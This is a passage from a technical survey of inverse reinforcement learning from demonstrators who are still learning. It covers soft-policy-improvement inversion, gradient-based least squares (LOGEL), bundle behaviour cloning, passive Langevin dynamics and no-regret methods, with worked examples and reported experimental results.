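This is a soft policy improvement. It uses the Boltzmann policy formula, but with values calculated as if the person will keep behaving as before.

An observer who knows both policies can run the update backward:

1. Take logs. Then (1/β) log π₂(a | s) equals Q₁(s, a) minus a number that depends only on the state.
2. Reward shaping also shifts all the action values in a state by the same number. So (1/β) log π₂(a | s) is the exact action value, under the old policy, of a shaped version of the true reward.
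3. Subtract the discounted value of the next state, as ValueWalk does, to leave the immediate reward.

The result is

r̂(s, a) = (1/β) × [ log π₂(a | s) + γ × (average of D(s′) over the possible next states) ]

where D(s′) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one in state s′, a measure of how much the policy changed there. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̂ equals the true reward up to shaping and has the same best policy.

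A small example shows why the observer needs the old policy too. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9. At a junction, a person can turn right and go home, or turn left to a village. Neither turn has a reward of its own. In the village, they choose between a café worth 2 and a bench worth 0, and then the trip ends. At first they choose at random everywhere. After one soft improvement, they turn left with probability 0.82 and pick the café with probability 0.88. The table compares the total discounted rewards that two observers would infer, with the total for going home set to 0.

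| Course of action | True total | Inferred from both policies | Inferred from the new policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then café | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.41 |
| Left, then bench | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |

When the person decided how often to turn left, they still expected to end up on the bench half the time. An observer who thinks the new policy is settled assumes that they expected to end up at the café 88 percent of the time. Given that expectation, a 0.82 probability of turning left seems low, so the observer concludes that the person dislikes the trip to the village.

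If today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's situation, D is the same whichever option the person takes, so the correction has no effect and the estimate comes from the new policy alone. In the running example with routes A and B, a soft improver would immediately choose A with probability 0.73. The person in the example reaches that probability slowly, so an observer who applied the formula early would underestimate the difference, just as in the first view.

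### A sequence of improvements

Each pair of consecutive policies gives the true reward plus a different shaping term. Jacq and colleagues separate the two by looking for one reward function that fits every update, while letting each update have its own shaping function. If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, this can recover the reward up to a constant.

In practice the observer sees actions, not policies, so the algorithm fits a policy to each batch of trajectories by maximum likelihood, estimates how much the policy changed between batches, and then fits the common reward and the shaping functions by least squares. For large problems, the search had to start from the log of the last policy, which would be the right answer if the learner had finished learning. Otherwise the fit got stuck on rewards that did not carry over to new states.

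They first tested the formula on a grid world with two exactly known policies, one random and one a single soft improvement later. The learner scored −19.7 and then 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the best possible. Next they gave the observer only 1,000 recorded actions per update and the wrong β, and tried learners that broke the assumption:

| Learner | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
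|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps toward the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the difference was well within the variation between runs.

Jacq and colleagues also tested the observer on simulated robots learning to move. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a running robot and 1.53 with a four-legged one, but −0.99 with a hopping robot. The hopping robot often falls over early in training, and they suspect the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded.

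These scores measure the inferred reward's usefulness, not its accuracy. The researchers also stopped the learners before they reached their best performance, which left room to beat them.

### Gradient steps and least squares

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that human learners make mistakes and do not improve at every step. They assume only that the learner changes the policy in the direction that looks best from the current one, and a step that is too long can make the policy worse.

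Their learner's policy depends on a list of parameters θ, such as the log-odds of each choice. Let ψ(θ) be the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the entries of ψ(θ). Its gradient is therefore also linear in the weights. A learner who follows the gradient with learning rate ηₜ makes the update

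θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ Gₜ w

Gₜ is a table with a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which that feature's expected total changes as the parameter increases. The observer can work out Gₜ without knowing the reward, so the only unknown in the update is w.

In the two-route example, θ is the log-odds of choosing A and p is the probability of choosing it. The expected amount of the feature is p, and G is p(1 − p). If the person starts from even odds with a learning rate of 0.4 and a weight of 1, θ increases by 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.525. An observer who knows the learning rate can recover the true weight from this single update by dividing 0.1 by 0.4 × 0.25.

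With several steps and several weights, the observer chooses the w that makes the predicted steps as close as possible to the actual steps Δₜ = θₜ₊₁ − θₜ. Minimising the sum of squared differences gives

ŵ = (Σₜ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σₜ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The inverse exists only if every combination of weights would affect at least one step.

The formula gives a single estimate. To get a posterior, an observer could assume that each entry of Δₜ contains independent normal noise with variance σ². With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean ŵ and covariance σ²(Σₜ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹. This posterior would leave out the error in G. Ramponi and colleagues list uncertainty about the policy and the gradient as future work.

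If the observer doesn't know the learning rates, it can alternate between fitting them and fitting the weights until neither changes. This doesn't determine the scale of w, because doubling every learning rate and halving every weight produces the same steps. The ratios between the weights are still meaningful.

### How accurate the weights are

The observer usually has to estimate G from recorded trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

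(M/λ) × √(dq log(2/δ) / 2n) × [ √(log(dq)/m) + √(dq) ]

Here, n is the number of trajectories from each policy, m is the number of learning steps, d is the number of policy parameters, and q is the number of features. M limits the size of G, δ is part of the probability that the bound fails, and λ is small when some combination of weights hardly affects the steps.

More trajectories shrink the whole expression, but more learning steps shrink only the first term in the brackets. The remaining error is a bias, because random errors in G average out in GᵀΔ but not in GᵀG, where the formula squares them. If the true G is 0.25 at every step of the two-route example, and the observer's estimates of it have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated weight tends to 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.86 of the true weight as the number of steps grows.

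Ramponi and colleagues report that this bias did not seem to matter in their experiments. But they rescaled both sets of weights before comparing them, which would have hidden any error that shrank all the weights by the same factor.

A second theorem covers an observer who must also estimate the policies. It applies to a learner with a simple bell-shaped policy and one learning step, and the error again falls in proportion to 1/√n.

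Unlike in the first view, the late part of the record is the least useful here. A learner who has reached the best policy stops changing it, so Δ is zero. A regularised version of the formula, which Ramponi and colleagues suggest for cases where the inverse doesn't exist, would then return zero for every weight, even though the person still has preferences.

### Experiments with LOGEL

Ramponi and colleagues call the full method LOGEL. They tested it on a grid with five regions worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters, it could recover the weights from one learning step with a large batch of trajectories, or from several steps with only five trajectories each.

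They then hid the parameters and tried four kinds of learner. LOGEL recovered the weights for all four, including a Q-learner and two soft learners that do not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL on two of the others.

LOGEL also found a good reward for the hopping robot, where the earlier method had failed. But LOGEL had the advantage of fitting weights for two well-chosen features, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the earlier method had to learn a reward function from scratch with a neural network. On the reaching task, LOGEL's reward worked but led to slower learning.

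A preliminary test with a simulated car at a junction shows how much the measure of success matters. The car learned by a method that does not calculate the gradient of its policy.

| | Time | Jerk | Harsh braking | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.9980 |
| Inferred weights | 0.0401 | 0.0174 | 0.0000 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe these as quite similar, and in both rows crashes matter far more than anything else. But relative to crashes, the inferred weight on time is about 25 times too large. An assistant that used that weight to decide how long to wait for a safe gap would stop waiting much too soon.

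### Cloning policies from small bundles

Estimating a policy that keeps changing is hard because each version produces only a few actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and fits one policy to each bundle. If the learner changes slowly, the trajectories in a bundle come from nearly the same policy. The paper calls this method bundle behaviour cloning, since behaviour cloning is the standard name for fitting a policy to someone's actions.

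A larger bundle has more data but mixes more versions of the policy. Suppose a bundle has B trajectories of T steps, and the probabilities that consecutive policies give to any set of actions differ by at most ε. The expected squared error in the first policy of the bundle is then at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the probability of failure. The middle term falls as B grows and the other two rise, so some bundle size is best. If the learner changes quickly, bundling can do worse than fitting each trajectory separately.

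The bound is mainly useful for describing this trade-off. With the values used in the paper's experiment (γ = 0.999 and bundles of 15), the first term alone is about 56,000ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The proof also assumes that the policies in a bundle are independent, which Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

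Once the observer has a policy for each bundle, it treats the differences between successive policies as the learning steps and trains a neural network to predict rewards that would explain them. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features, but the observer must know the learning rate and see every state and action. Neural networks with different parameters can produce the same policy, so a difference in parameters may not reflect a change in the policy. To limit this problem, each cloned network starts from the previous one, and the reward model uses only the last layer.

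The test was a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 20 and penalties elsewhere. The learner produced 5,000 trajectories of 15 steps each, which made 333 bundles. A new policy trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 50 bundles were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. The estimates varied most between runs for squares the learner rarely visited.

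These results came from cloned networks with the same structure as the learner's. Halving the number of hidden units or increasing it by half made no difference, but doubling it lowered the average to 46.9, and adding a layer lowered the average to 52.2.

### Passive Langevin dynamics

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses the same steps differently, running a Markov chain to map out the learner's whole objective. Let R(θ) be the expected total reward of the policy with parameters θ. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that repeatedly takes a small step up the gradient of R and adds random noise. In the long run it visits each point with probability proportional to exp(βR), so it spends most of its time where R is high. Here β is a ratio of two step sizes and is unrelated to how rational the learner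 is.

The observer can therefore run the chain, measure the density of its points in each region, and take the log. If the density near one policy is about 2.7 times the density near another, βR is higher by 1 at the first. This estimates R up to an unknown additive constant and scale.

Like PolicyWalk, this method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, but its chain moves among policies instead of reward functions. The spread of its points shows how reward varies across policies, so a wide spread doesn't mean the observer is unsure. To get preference weights, the observer would need a further step, such as fitting the estimated R(θ) as a weighted sum of the feature totals ψ(θ).

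The ordinary version of the walk needs the gradient at the chain's own position, but the observer only sees the gradients that the learner happens to calculate. The method is passive in this sense. Let xₖ be the chain's position, θₖ the learner's parameters and gₖ the learner's noisy gradient at θₖ. The update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + μ [ K(θₖ − xₖ) × (β/2) gₖ + ∇π₀(xₖ) ] π₀(xₖ) + √μ π₀(xₖ) nₖ

Here μ is a small step size, nₖ is standard normal noise, and π₀ is the probability density, with gradient ∇π₀, from which the learner draws its starting points. The observer receives more gradients from regions where learners often start, and the terms with π₀ correct for this.

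The kernel K sets how much each gradient counts. It is usually a bell curve centred on zero, so gradients calculated close to the chain's position count much more than distant ones. With a width of 0.1, a gradient calculated 0.1 away counts 61 percent as much as one calculated at the chain's position, and one calculated 0.3 away counts 1 percent as much. A narrow kernel keeps out misleading gradients but leaves most of the data with almost no effect.

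This waste is severe when the policy has many parameters, because the learner is almost never close to the chain. For a problem with 124 parameters, Krishnamurthy and Yin used a version that collects 100 gradients before each step and averages them according to their distance from the chain. This version also does not require π₀.

The observer must see the learner's parameters at every step, since it reconstructs the gradient from the difference between consecutive values. It also needs either one learner that restarts many times from random points or many learners with the same objective. In the simplest example, 100,000 learners took 100 steps each. The long-run result holds as the step size and the kernel width go to zero.

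Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, worked out how close the chain gets in a limited time. Part of the error comes from the step size, and part comes from the starting point and fades exponentially. For a target accuracy δ, their theorem allows a step size of at most (δ/log(1/δ))². When δ is 0.01, that limit is about 0.000005, and the number of steps needed is about a million times β times a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. They also prove that, with suitable settings, an observer can estimate the objective from the samples to any desired accuracy with high probability.

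Their theorem requires that the learner's gradients stay above some minimum size, so the learner has to restart whenever it gets close to a peak. As that minimum approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. A learner that settles on one policy gives this method as little information as it gives least squares.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the method to an adversary's radar or other sensor that is learning to track a target. A passive method suits this setting because the observer can't tell an adversary where to calculate gradients. The paper uses the 2021 algorithm, whose constant step size also lets it follow an objective that changes over time.

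### Do people reveal gradients, or follow them?

These methods suit an observer watching a machine. A person has no list of parameters for the observer to read, and may not learn by following a gradient.

Bundling addresses the missing parameters, but it takes a lot of data. In the two-route example, one gradient step raised the probability of choosing A from 0.50 to 0.525. To measure that step with a standard error of 20 percent of its size, an observer would need about 20,000 choices from each of the two policies. The learner of Sivakumar and colleagues took 75,000 actions. A person making ten choices a day would need about 20 years to make that many. Describing the policy with a few parameters would reduce the number of choices needed, because each choice would then be evidence about many situations.

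The observer also has to assume which parameters the learner adjusts, and the inferred weights depend on that assumption. The steepest direction for someone who adjusts log-odds may not be the steepest for someone who adjusts probabilities. Sivakumar and colleagues got a poor result with an oversized network, which suggests that a wrong assumption can make the estimate much worse.

People may not follow gradients. Ramponi and colleagues cite a review of human reinforcement learning as some evidence that people do something similar, but their better reply is that LOGEL worked even on learners that didn't follow gradients. Jacq and colleagues had similar success with learners that violated their assumption. However, all of these learners were simulated, and all were moving toward the best policy in some way.

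An observer could also assume less by using T-REX, a method that needs only a ranking of trajectories from worse to better. Ramponi and colleagues tested it by ranking trajectories in the order they occurred, though they note that it was not designed for this problem. T-REX found a usable reward for the hopping robot, but not as good as LOGEL's, and it failed on the reaching task.

The least-squares formula can give the wrong weights when the person learns by correcting beliefs rather than by taking gradient steps. In the two-route example, the person's log-odds move a tenth of the remaining way to 1 at each choice. An observer who assumes gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.4 would infer the correct weight of 1 from the first step, but 0.39 from the step after choice 10 and less than 0.01 from the step after choice 50. The steps shrink because the person has less left to learn, and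 the observer mistakes this for indifference. Fitting a separate learning rate for each step would account for the slowdown, but then the observer could infer only the ratios between weights.

The ratios can be wrong too, as with the driver who knows from the start how much they dislike long trips and learns only about scenery. Every change in their policy comes from what they learn about scenery. If travel time and scenery vary independently among the roads, the formula gives scenery a positive weight and travel time a weight of zero. The driver's first choices would have shown that they prefer shorter trips, but the formula estimates the weights from how the policy changes afterward.

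## Fourth view: assume only that the demonstrator does well on average

Gradient methods go wrong when the person learns in a way the observer did not expect. To avoid this, an observer can assume nothing about how the person learns, only that they do nearly as well over the whole record as they could have done. The usual measure is average regret:

average regret = (1/T) × [ highest total from repeating one action T times − total the person actually received ]

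A no-regret learner is someone whose average regret goes to zero as T grows. They may experiment systematically, copy a neighbour or follow hunches, and the observer doesn't need to know which.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that many simple procedures satisfy this assumption. One is exponential weights, in which the learner adds up the payoffs each option would have given so far and is more likely to choose options with higher totals. With k options whose payoffs are between 0 and 1, its expected average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n), even if an opponent sets the payoffs. For two options, that is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 1,000. But some natural rules fail to satisfy the assumption. For example, a learner who always picks the option with the highest total so far can get nothing if the payoffs alternate in an unlucky order,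 even though sticking with either option would have given a payoff in half the rounds.

The assumption excludes the person in the running example. They keep taking the worse route on 27 mornings in 100 and lose 1 each time, so their average regret approaches 0.27 rather than zero. Exponential weights avoids this because it works like a Boltzmann policy whose β keeps growing, so the frequency of its mistakes falls toward zero.

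Suppose an observer assumes anyway that this person's average regret is at most 0.1. If A is better by w, choosing A 73 percent of the time gives an average regret of 0.27w, so A can be better by at most 0.37. If B is better by w, the average regret is 0.73w, so B can be better by at most 0.14. This range excludes the true value of 1. A difference of zero satisfies any regret limit, because neither choice causes regret when A and B are equally good.

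### Values and regret in advertising auctions

The observer can rule out indifference if the person pays for what they choose. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies auctions in which advertisers bid an amount per click for space beside search results and pay only when someone clicks. The unknown preference weight is v, the value of a click in dollars.

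Earlier methods assumed that the bidders had reached an equilibrium, where each bid is the best response to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues consider this unrealistic in a market where advertisers keep adding and removing ads and the platform keeps running experiments. Low regret is a weaker assumption, because it holds for bidders in equilibrium, who have no regret, and can also hold for bidders who aren't in equilibrium.

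For each alternative bid b′, the observer works out what would have happened if the advertiser had bid b′ throughout and everyone else had bid as they did. Let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in average clicks and ΔC(b′) the change in average cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

The rationalizable set contains every pair (v, ε) that satisfies all these inequalities. Alternatives that would have won fewer clicks put a lower limit on v, and those that would have won more put an upper limit on it, because if v were higher, the advertiser should have bought the extra clicks.

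For a small example, suppose only three bids are possible and competition is the same every day:

| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | $10 |
| Middle | 40 | $30 |
| High | 50 | $50 |

An advertiser who is still experimenting bids low on half the days and high on the other half, which averages 35 clicks for $30. The three alternatives give these limits:

- Always bidding low would have meant 15 fewer clicks and saved $20, so v ≥ (20 − ε)/15.
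- Always bidding in the middle would have meant 5 more clicks at the same cost, so v ≤ ε/5.
- Always bidding high would have meant 15 more clicks for another $20, so v ≤ (20 + ε)/15.

The table compares this advertiser with one who always makes the middle bid.

| Regret allowed per day | Possible values, experimenting advertiser | Possible values, steady advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | $1.00 to $2.00 |
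| $5 | $1.00 only | $0.75 to $2.50 |
| $6 | $0.93 to $1.20 | $0.70 to $2.60 |
| $10 | $0.67 to $2.00 | $0.50 to $3.00 |

The steady advertiser may be bidding perfectly, but the observer can still only narrow the value to between $1 and $2, because the middle bid is best for any value in that range. The experimenting advertiser must have a regret of at least $5 a day, and only a value of $1 gives a regret that low. An observer who needs a single number can report this minimum-regret value, but it may be wrong, because an advertiser with a true value of $1.50 could have produced the same record with a regret of $7.50.

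The same procedure works for real auctions, where bids are in whole cents and the number of alternatives is finite. The observer calculates ΔP and ΔC for each alternative, then goes through a list of regret levels, finding the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit at each level. The minimum regret is the smallest level at which the highest lower limit doesn't exceed the lowest upper limit.

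As Hartline points out, the set has no statistical error if the observer knows exactly what every alternative bid would have won. Nekipelov and colleagues instead estimate these outcomes from a sample of auctions. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, the error in the set's boundary shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N^(1/3) for N sampled auctions, almost as fast as for estimates that assume equilibrium. A larger sample locates the boundary more precisely but doesn't reduce the steady advertiser's range to a single value.

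### What the bids on Bing showed

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often (up to several times an hour) and so were probably using software. Each account placed separate bids on many listings, which are pairs of an ad and a search term.

To compare listings of different sizes, they measured regret as a fraction of the profit that the best fixed bid would have earned. About 30 percent of an account's listings were consistent with almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.4, so on average these listings earned about a fifth less than they would have with the best fixed bid. The researchers interpret this to mean that bidding has settled on some listings while the software is still learning on others. Advertisers bid about 60 percent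 of their inferred value on average, and slightly less on listings with higher regret.

The researchers chose the value that minimised each listing's regret, so these regrets are the lowest that fit the data and the true ones may be higher. The 60 percent figure also depends on this choice, and the true values are unknown.

### Copying the last action

Without payments, an observer of a no-regret learner can still find out what to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a very simple strategy, which is to predict that the person's last action is the best one. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret after T steps is at most f(T). Proposition 3 states that an observer who always takes the predicted action has a total regret of at most

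1 + f(T)

At each step after the first, the observer loses exactly what the person lost one step earlier. On the first step, the observer has nothing to copy and must guess, which adds a loss of at most 1. If the person's regret after 10,000 steps is 100, the observer's is at most 101.

Corollary 1 extends this to environments with several states, where the observer copies the person's last action in the current state. The bound becomes |S| + f(T), allowing one wrong guess in each of the |S| states. This assumes that a wrong guess loses at most one step's reward, which isn't always true. If the first junction leads irreversibly either to a road that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives nothing, an observer who guesses wrong there loses the reward from the whole trip. The bound is more reliable if the observer only makes predictions while the person drives.

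The copying strategy never estimates how much better one action is than another, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every no-regret learner. The proof uses a person who chooses A at every step. Consider two possible sets of rewards:

- A and B are both worth 0.5.
- A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

In both cases, the person has zero regret and the observer sees the same record. The difference between A and B is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any estimate of it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. This is true at every step, so the total error in the worse case grows in proportion to T.

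Lemma 1 proves this for the straight-line distance between the true and estimated rewards, and Proposition 2 proves it for the largest error in any one reward. Proposition 1 covers an observer who only wants to predict how a Boltzmann person with those rewards would choose. If β is 1, that person would choose A half the time in the first case and 73 percent of the time in the second, and the observer cannot tell which case is true.

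These are worst-case results. A person who tries every option before committing to one may reveal more than a person who always chooses A, but an observer who assumes only low regret cannot count on this.

By contrast, the averaging strategy from the first view does recover the rewards of a learner who converges to a Boltzmann policy, because that learner keeps making mistakes that reveal relative rewards, information a no-regret learner may never provide. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) reports a similar result for a moderator who recommends actions to players and observes their responses. The moderator can learn the players' preferences from noisy responses, up to a set of equivalent ones, but this becomes impossible as the players become perfectly rational.

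### When costs change

Copying works only while the best action stays the same. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) considers options whose costs change between rounds. The person and the observer both see the costs in advance, but only the person sees the rewards.

Choices also reveal more when costs vary. Suppose route A has a toll that changes from day to day, and the person takes A when the toll is 0.8 and B when it is 1.3. If neither choice was a mistake, A's advantage is between 0.8 and 1.3. If the person's total regret could be as high as 0.3, A's advantage is between 0.5 and 1.6. Choices at other tolls within that range could narrow it, whereas a person who always travels toll-free might never reveal more than which route they prefer.

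Alaei and colleagues keep track of every combination of average rewards that fits the choices so far and the regret limit. In each round, the observer picks the option that is best for the largest share of these combinations. With k options, the observer's total regret is at most a constant times

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T

The bound grows only slightly faster than the person's own regret over time, but its factor of k⁴ is 10,000 for ten options. The observer must also calculate the volume of k-dimensional shapes in every round, so the method is mainly a proof that prediction is possible.

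An observer may even be able to set the costs. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator offers payments to no-regret players in order to learn the differences between their utilities. Because the mediator intervenes, the impossibility result for observers who only watch does not apply.

### Declared limits on suboptimality

Kim and colleagues use a similar set for reward functions in environments with many states. Their feasible reward set contains every reward function under which each demonstrator k is within a declared limit εₖ of optimal.

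Let dₖ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Their score is the sum of dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in the rewards. The best possible score is not linear, because it involves a maximum over policies. The observer therefore adds an unknown number V(s) for each state and requires that

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a

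(1 − γ) × (average of V over starting states) − (score of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ for every k

The first condition makes V(s) at least as high as the value of any policy from that state. The second requires each demonstrator's score to be within εₖ of the best possible score. Both conditions are linear in r and V, so ordinary linear-programming software can search the set. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one.

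In the two-route example, suppose the person's share of A choices rises over three sessions and the observer declares a separate limit for each:

| Session | Share of A choices | Declared limit | Possible advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 to 1 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.50 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 1 |

The overlap is −0.05 to 0.50. The late session almost rules out B being better. The middle session sets the upper limit, because someone who chose B a fifth of the time and still lost at most 0.10 on average cannot strongly prefer A. If the true limit on average loss in that session were 0.20, the overlap would extend to 1.

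Another demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a large enough share of time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before. The share is large enough if dividing it by the number of pairs already visited gives more than the new limit. With 10 visited pairs and a share of 0.2, the condition holds if the limit is below 0.02. The set can also shrink when the condition doesn't hold.

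They also prove that the set can identify optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together rule out the wrong rewards. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This error fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with 20. With a likelihood method that used a fixed β, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, because the method gave high rewards to the long routes that most demonstrators took.

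In a second test, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the likelihood method. None of the demonstrators in either test was learning.

Even when the method identifies the best behaviour, the weights can remain uncertain. A reward function that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. Kim and colleagues choose among the reward functions that fit the constraints by maximising the gap between the demonstrators' average score and that of a policy known to be worse, such as random behaviour. This excludes the constant reward if another reward function that fits can separate the two scores, but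 it adds an assumption about which reward function is likely.

### Comparing a set with a posterior

A set includes every value the observer cannot rule out but doesn't rank them. If the regret limit is correct and the observer has calculated the outcomes accurately, the set is certain to contain the true value. A posterior also shows which values are more likely, but to compute it the observer needs a prior and a model of how probable each choice was.

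Recent work still treats the set as useful in itself. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) estimates every combination of payoffs that fits the players' exact or approximate equilibrium behaviour. An auction designer could then check whether a planned change works for all of these combinations.

The simplest way to turn a set into probabilities is to treat every value in it as equally likely, as Alaei and colleagues in effect do when they choose the option that is best for the largest share of the set. The result depends on the scale used to measure the values, and the right scale can't be determined from the bids. For the experimenting advertiser with a regret limit of $10, the set runs from $0.67 to $2. If values are equally likely on a dollar scale, the probability that a click is worth more than $1 is 0.75. If they are equally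 likely on a logarithmic scale, it is 0.63.

The person who always chooses A is a more extreme case. Suppose the observer's prior treats every pair of rewards between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the observer rules out the pairs where B is better. The expected advantage of A is then 1/3. The observer learns from the choices only that A is at least as good as B, so the 1/3 depends on the prior no matter how many choices are recorded.

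Nisan and Noti (2017), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume instead that people are less likely to behave in ways that they would regret more. They weight each possible value by

(prior probability) × exp(−λ × average regret)

and take the weighted average as their estimate. The parameter λ sets how quickly the weight falls as regret rises. For the experimenting advertiser, regret rises by $15 for each dollar that v falls below $1, but by only $5 for each dollar that it rises above $1, up to $2. Higher values therefore get more weight. With a flat prior on non-negative values and a λ of 0.2 per dollar of regret, the estimate is $1.32 with a standard deviation of $0.55. With a λ of 1 it is $1.13, and as λ grows it approaches the minimum-regret value of $1.

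This weighting is a posterior only if the sum of the weights over all possible behaviour is the same for every value, because the observer must divide by that sum to turn the weights into probabilities of behaviour. Nisan and Noti make this assumption and acknowledge that it isn't realistic, though in their laboratory data the method came closer to the true values than minimum regret did.

Because the quantal regret formula uses average regret, a second week identical to the first leaves the estimate and its standard deviation unchanged. In Boltzmann inference, the second week would double the log-likelihood and narrow the posterior. The standard deviation from quantal regret with a fixed λ therefore doesn't measure how much data the observer has.

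### When the best action is enough

An assistant that chooses someone's usual route each morning, with the same roads and no tolls, can copy a low-regret learner. But if the assistant has to decide whether to pay a toll of 0.6, it has to determine whether A's advantage exceeds 0.6.

Predicting the person's next choice requires a learning rule as well as the weights, because many different sequences of choices have low regret. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) therefore estimated each advertiser's value by quantal regret and then fitted a rule for how the advertiser changed its bids. They used two weeks of Bing data and compared the predictions with those of standard forecasting methods that used only past bids. When conditions were stable, the best forecasting method had an average error of 10.4 percent, and a rule that adjusts bids by gradient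 steps had an average error of 12.0 percent. When they fitted the methods to bids made at night and predicted higher daytime bids, the gradient rule's error was 16.5 percent and the best forecasting method's was 19.1 percent. A model in which advertisers always made the best response to the previous hour did worse than the gradient rule in both tests, with errors of 27.4 and 19.7 percent.

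## Whether uncertainty shrinks as the policy converges

As a person's policy converges, an observer may or may not become more certain of their weights, depending on what the policy converges to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that the occasional mistakes of a person with a fixed β keep revealing relative rewards, while a no-regret learner may reveal only the best action.

Fisher information measures how much each choice adds to what the observer knows, which makes the comparison more precise. The calculations below for routes A and B are illustrations, not published results.

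### Beliefs that catch up while β stays fixed

In the running example, the person's log-odds of choosing A before choice t are βwgₜ, where gₜ = 1 − 0.9ᵗ is the fraction of the true difference they have learned so far. If w were slightly larger, a fully informed person's log-odds would rise by β times the increase. The learner's rise by only βgₜ times the increase. Information depends on the square of this slope, so choice t provides

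Iₜ = β² pₜ(1 − pₜ) gₜ²

where pₜ is the probability of choosing A. With β and w both equal to 1, the values are:

| Choice t | Fraction learned gₜ | Information Iₜ | Share of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.040 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.096 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.160 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.195 | 99% |

The information from each choice starts at zero and rises to 0.197, the same as for a settled person. From then on, the uncertainty falls at the fixed-policy rate of 1/√n. Over the whole record, the observer gets about 2.6 fewer units of information because the person is learning, a loss equal to about 13 choices by a settled person.

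Slower learning delays this but doesn't change the final rate, if the observer knows the learning curve. After 10,000 choices, the standard deviation for the slow learner from the first view is 0.025, close to the 0.023 for a settled person.

### Choices that become more and more decisive

Now suppose the person knows the true difference from the start, but β rises on a schedule the observer knows. Each choice provides information βₜ²pₜ(1 − pₜ). As β rises, a small change in the weight has a larger effect on the log-odds, so βₜ² grows. But the chance of choosing B shrinks roughly like exp(−βₜw), which eventually outweighs the growth in βₜ².

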